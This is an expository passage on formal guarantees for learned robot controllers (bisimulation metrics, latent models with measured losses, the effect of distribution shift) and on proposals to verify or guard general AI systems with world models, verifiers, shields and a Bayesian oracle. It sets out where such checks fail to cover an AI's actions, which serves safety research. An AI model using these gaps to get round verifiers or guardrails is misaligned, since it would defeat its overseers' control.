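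Saoud and colleagues extend their paired abstractions for monotone systems to sampled data. In a monotone system, two samples with the same input bound the next state from every state between them. If a corridor robot moves from 3 to 4.1 metres and from 3.5 to 4.6 metres under the same input, then that input takes it from any position between 3 and 3.5 metres to a position between 4.1 and 4.6 metres. The bound requires neither a Lipschitz constant nor an exceptional share μ.

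### States that an agent learns

A robot that receives only camera images has no short list of state variables to divide into cells. Its designers can train a network to compress each image into a *latent state*, which may be one of a few thousand codes. They must then decide which images may share a code.

*Bisimulation metrics* give one answer. They replace the yes-or-no question of whether two states match with a distance:

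d(x, y) = max over u of ( |r(x, u) − r(y, u)| + γ · W(x, y, u) ).

Here r is the reward, γ is the discount factor, and W is the smallest average distance between the next states over all ways of drawing them in pairs. The best achievable total rewards from x and y differ by at most d(x, y).

Pablo Castro and Doina Precup used such distances to transfer policies in *Using Bisimulation for Policy Transfer in MDPs* (2010). For each state of a new task, the agent finds a close state in a task it has already solved and copies that state's best action, or takes the action that matches it most closely. If the distance is d, the optimal values of the two states differ by at most d, and so do the values of the two actions. A single copied action therefore loses at most 2d in value. An agent that copies every action loses at most 2d/(1 − γ) in total if no distance exceeds d.

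This bound covers every state, but it depends on the reward, so it has to be recomputed for each new goal, whereas a simulation relation between movements does not. Computing d exactly requires a full model of both tasks and can take more work than solving the new task.

A learned representation can also discard what a later task needs. In *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (2021), Amy Zhang and others trained networks to give images similar codes when their bisimulation distance is small. This helps an agent ignore clouds and other distractions. But if the reward never depends on the charging plate in the corridor, and the plate doesn't affect the robot's movement, images with and without the plate can get the same code. A controller that receives only the code then can't follow a new instruction to stay off the plate.

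Florent Delgrange, Ann Nowé and Guillermo Pérez attach guarantees to latent states in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction of Markov Decision Processes* (2022). They train a finite latent model together with a policy that acts on it, and measure two losses while the policy runs. L_r is the average error in the predicted reward, and L_p is the average error in the predicted distribution of the next latent state. The average difference between the policy's value in the real environment and in the latent model is at most

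(L_r + γ · K · L_p) / (1 − γ),

where K bounds how much values vary between latent states. With K = 1, γ = 0.99, no error in the reward and L_p = 0.001, this is about 0.1. Engineers can run a model checker on the latent model and carry the result over with this correction.

The number of samples needed to estimate the losses doesn't depend on how many state variables the robot has. About 1.8 million independent samples are enough to estimate the average of a loss between 0 and 1 to within 0.001 at 95% confidence.

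### All states or the states that one policy visits

A simulation relation must hold for every state, but a learned loss gains this efficiency by limiting only the average error over the states that one policy visits. A new task usually requires a different policy, so that limit may not apply.

Suppose the robot's old task keeps it in the left half of the corridor 99.9% of the time. Its latent model is perfect there and always wrong in the right half, so the average error is 0.001. If a new goal at the right end keeps the robot in the right half almost all the time, the average error rises to nearly 1, although the floor, the robot and the model have not changed.

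In general, if the new policy visits no state more than k times as often as the old one, the new loss is at most k times the old loss. In the example, k is about 1,000, so the bound is useless. If the new policy reaches states that the old one never visited, no finite k exists.

Planning with the learned model can make this worse. A planner compares many routes and picks the one that looks best, so it favours routes that look good only because the model is wrong about them. If the model omits a wall, the average loss may barely change, but the planner may still choose a route through the wall because it looks like a short cut.

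| Method | Where the guarantee applies | Effect of a new controller |
|---|---|---|
| Relation checked on a full grid | Every state | None |
| PAC abstraction | All but a share μ of each cell | May keep returning to the exceptions |
| Exact bisimulation metric | Every state, for one reward | None, but a new reward requires a new metric |
| Latent model with measured losses | On average, over the states one policy visits | May invalidate the guarantee |

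Delgrange, Nowé, Pérez and others simplify the problem in *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (2025) by fixing the policies. The environment is a known map of rooms, but the dynamics inside each room are unknown. The agent learns policies for getting through each room, along with latent models and bounds on the models' errors. For a task on the map, a synthesis algorithm then chooses which policy to use in each room, and the guarantees for the rooms combine into one for the whole task.

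The policy inside a room stays the same when the destination changes, so the robot still largely visits the states that the measurements covered. But the route determines which door the robot enters by. If it mostly used the north door in training and now always uses the south one, the states it visits in the room will differ, and a guarantee for the new route has to account for this. A new kind of room requires new training and measurements.

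### World models for general AI systems

Several researchers want to extend this kind of assurance from robots to general AI systems, which might write software, run laboratories or advise governments. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and others, 2024) describes a family of approaches with three components. A *world model* describes how the system's outputs affect the world, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model.

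The world model is an abstraction in the sense used here, so someone also has to show that it covers everything that could happen. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much assurance they provide. A learned black-box simulator is near the bottom, and a model formally verified as a sound abstraction of the laws of physics is near the top.

Critics doubt that anyone can build such a model for an open world. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that strong guarantees about real outcomes would need detailed models of things like human bodies and societies, and data about their current state that nobody can collect. Engineers can find every arrow for the corridor because the next position depends on only three numbers, but nobody has a comparable list for the possible effects of an email.

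It is also harder to label whether a piece of advice harms someone than whether a robot touches a wall, which can be determined from the robot's position. Whether the advice is harmful may depend on events years later and on what counts as harm.

The objection is that nobody knows how to build an abstraction of the open world that is sound, detailed enough to permit useful actions and simple enough to check. A sound abstraction does exist, because the one-state model is sound for any system, but it is useless.

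One reply is to narrow the task. An AI system that controls only a power grid or a chemical plant acts through a few known channels, and engineers already have models of these systems with error bounds. A verifier could check each proposed action before it takes effect, as a shield does. This seems the most convincing reply, but it gives no assurance about a general assistant with internet access. An attacker or a careless operator can also still act in ways the model doesn't cover.

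Another reply is to accept probabilities instead of certainty. Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and others, in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), consider a system that keeps many theories of the world and blocks an action if a sufficiently plausible theory predicts harm. This doesn't require a single correct model, but the true theory, or one close enough to it, must be among those considered, and data from inside the system cannot establish that. Bengio and others built on this approach in 2025 by proposing a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own and could act as a guardrail for other systems.

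*AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* recommends monitoring the assumptions behind a proof. This would also be harder for a general AI system, because many of the assumptions would have the status "unknown".

A world model might also come from the AI system itself. In *General Agents Contain World Models* (2025), Jonathan Richens and others prove that an agent that reliably achieves a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment, and that an observer can recover this model from the agent's choices. The recovered probabilities become more accurate as the agent handles longer goals. The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and that the agent can fully observe it. It also assumes a limit on the agent's failures for each goal in the range, which tests on a sample of goals cannot establish.

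Even accurate probabilities may not be enough to establish a simulation relation. If each recovered probability can be off by 0.01, an observer cannot distinguish a transition that never happens from one that happens once in a hundred attempts, and a proof that every run is safe depends on that difference.
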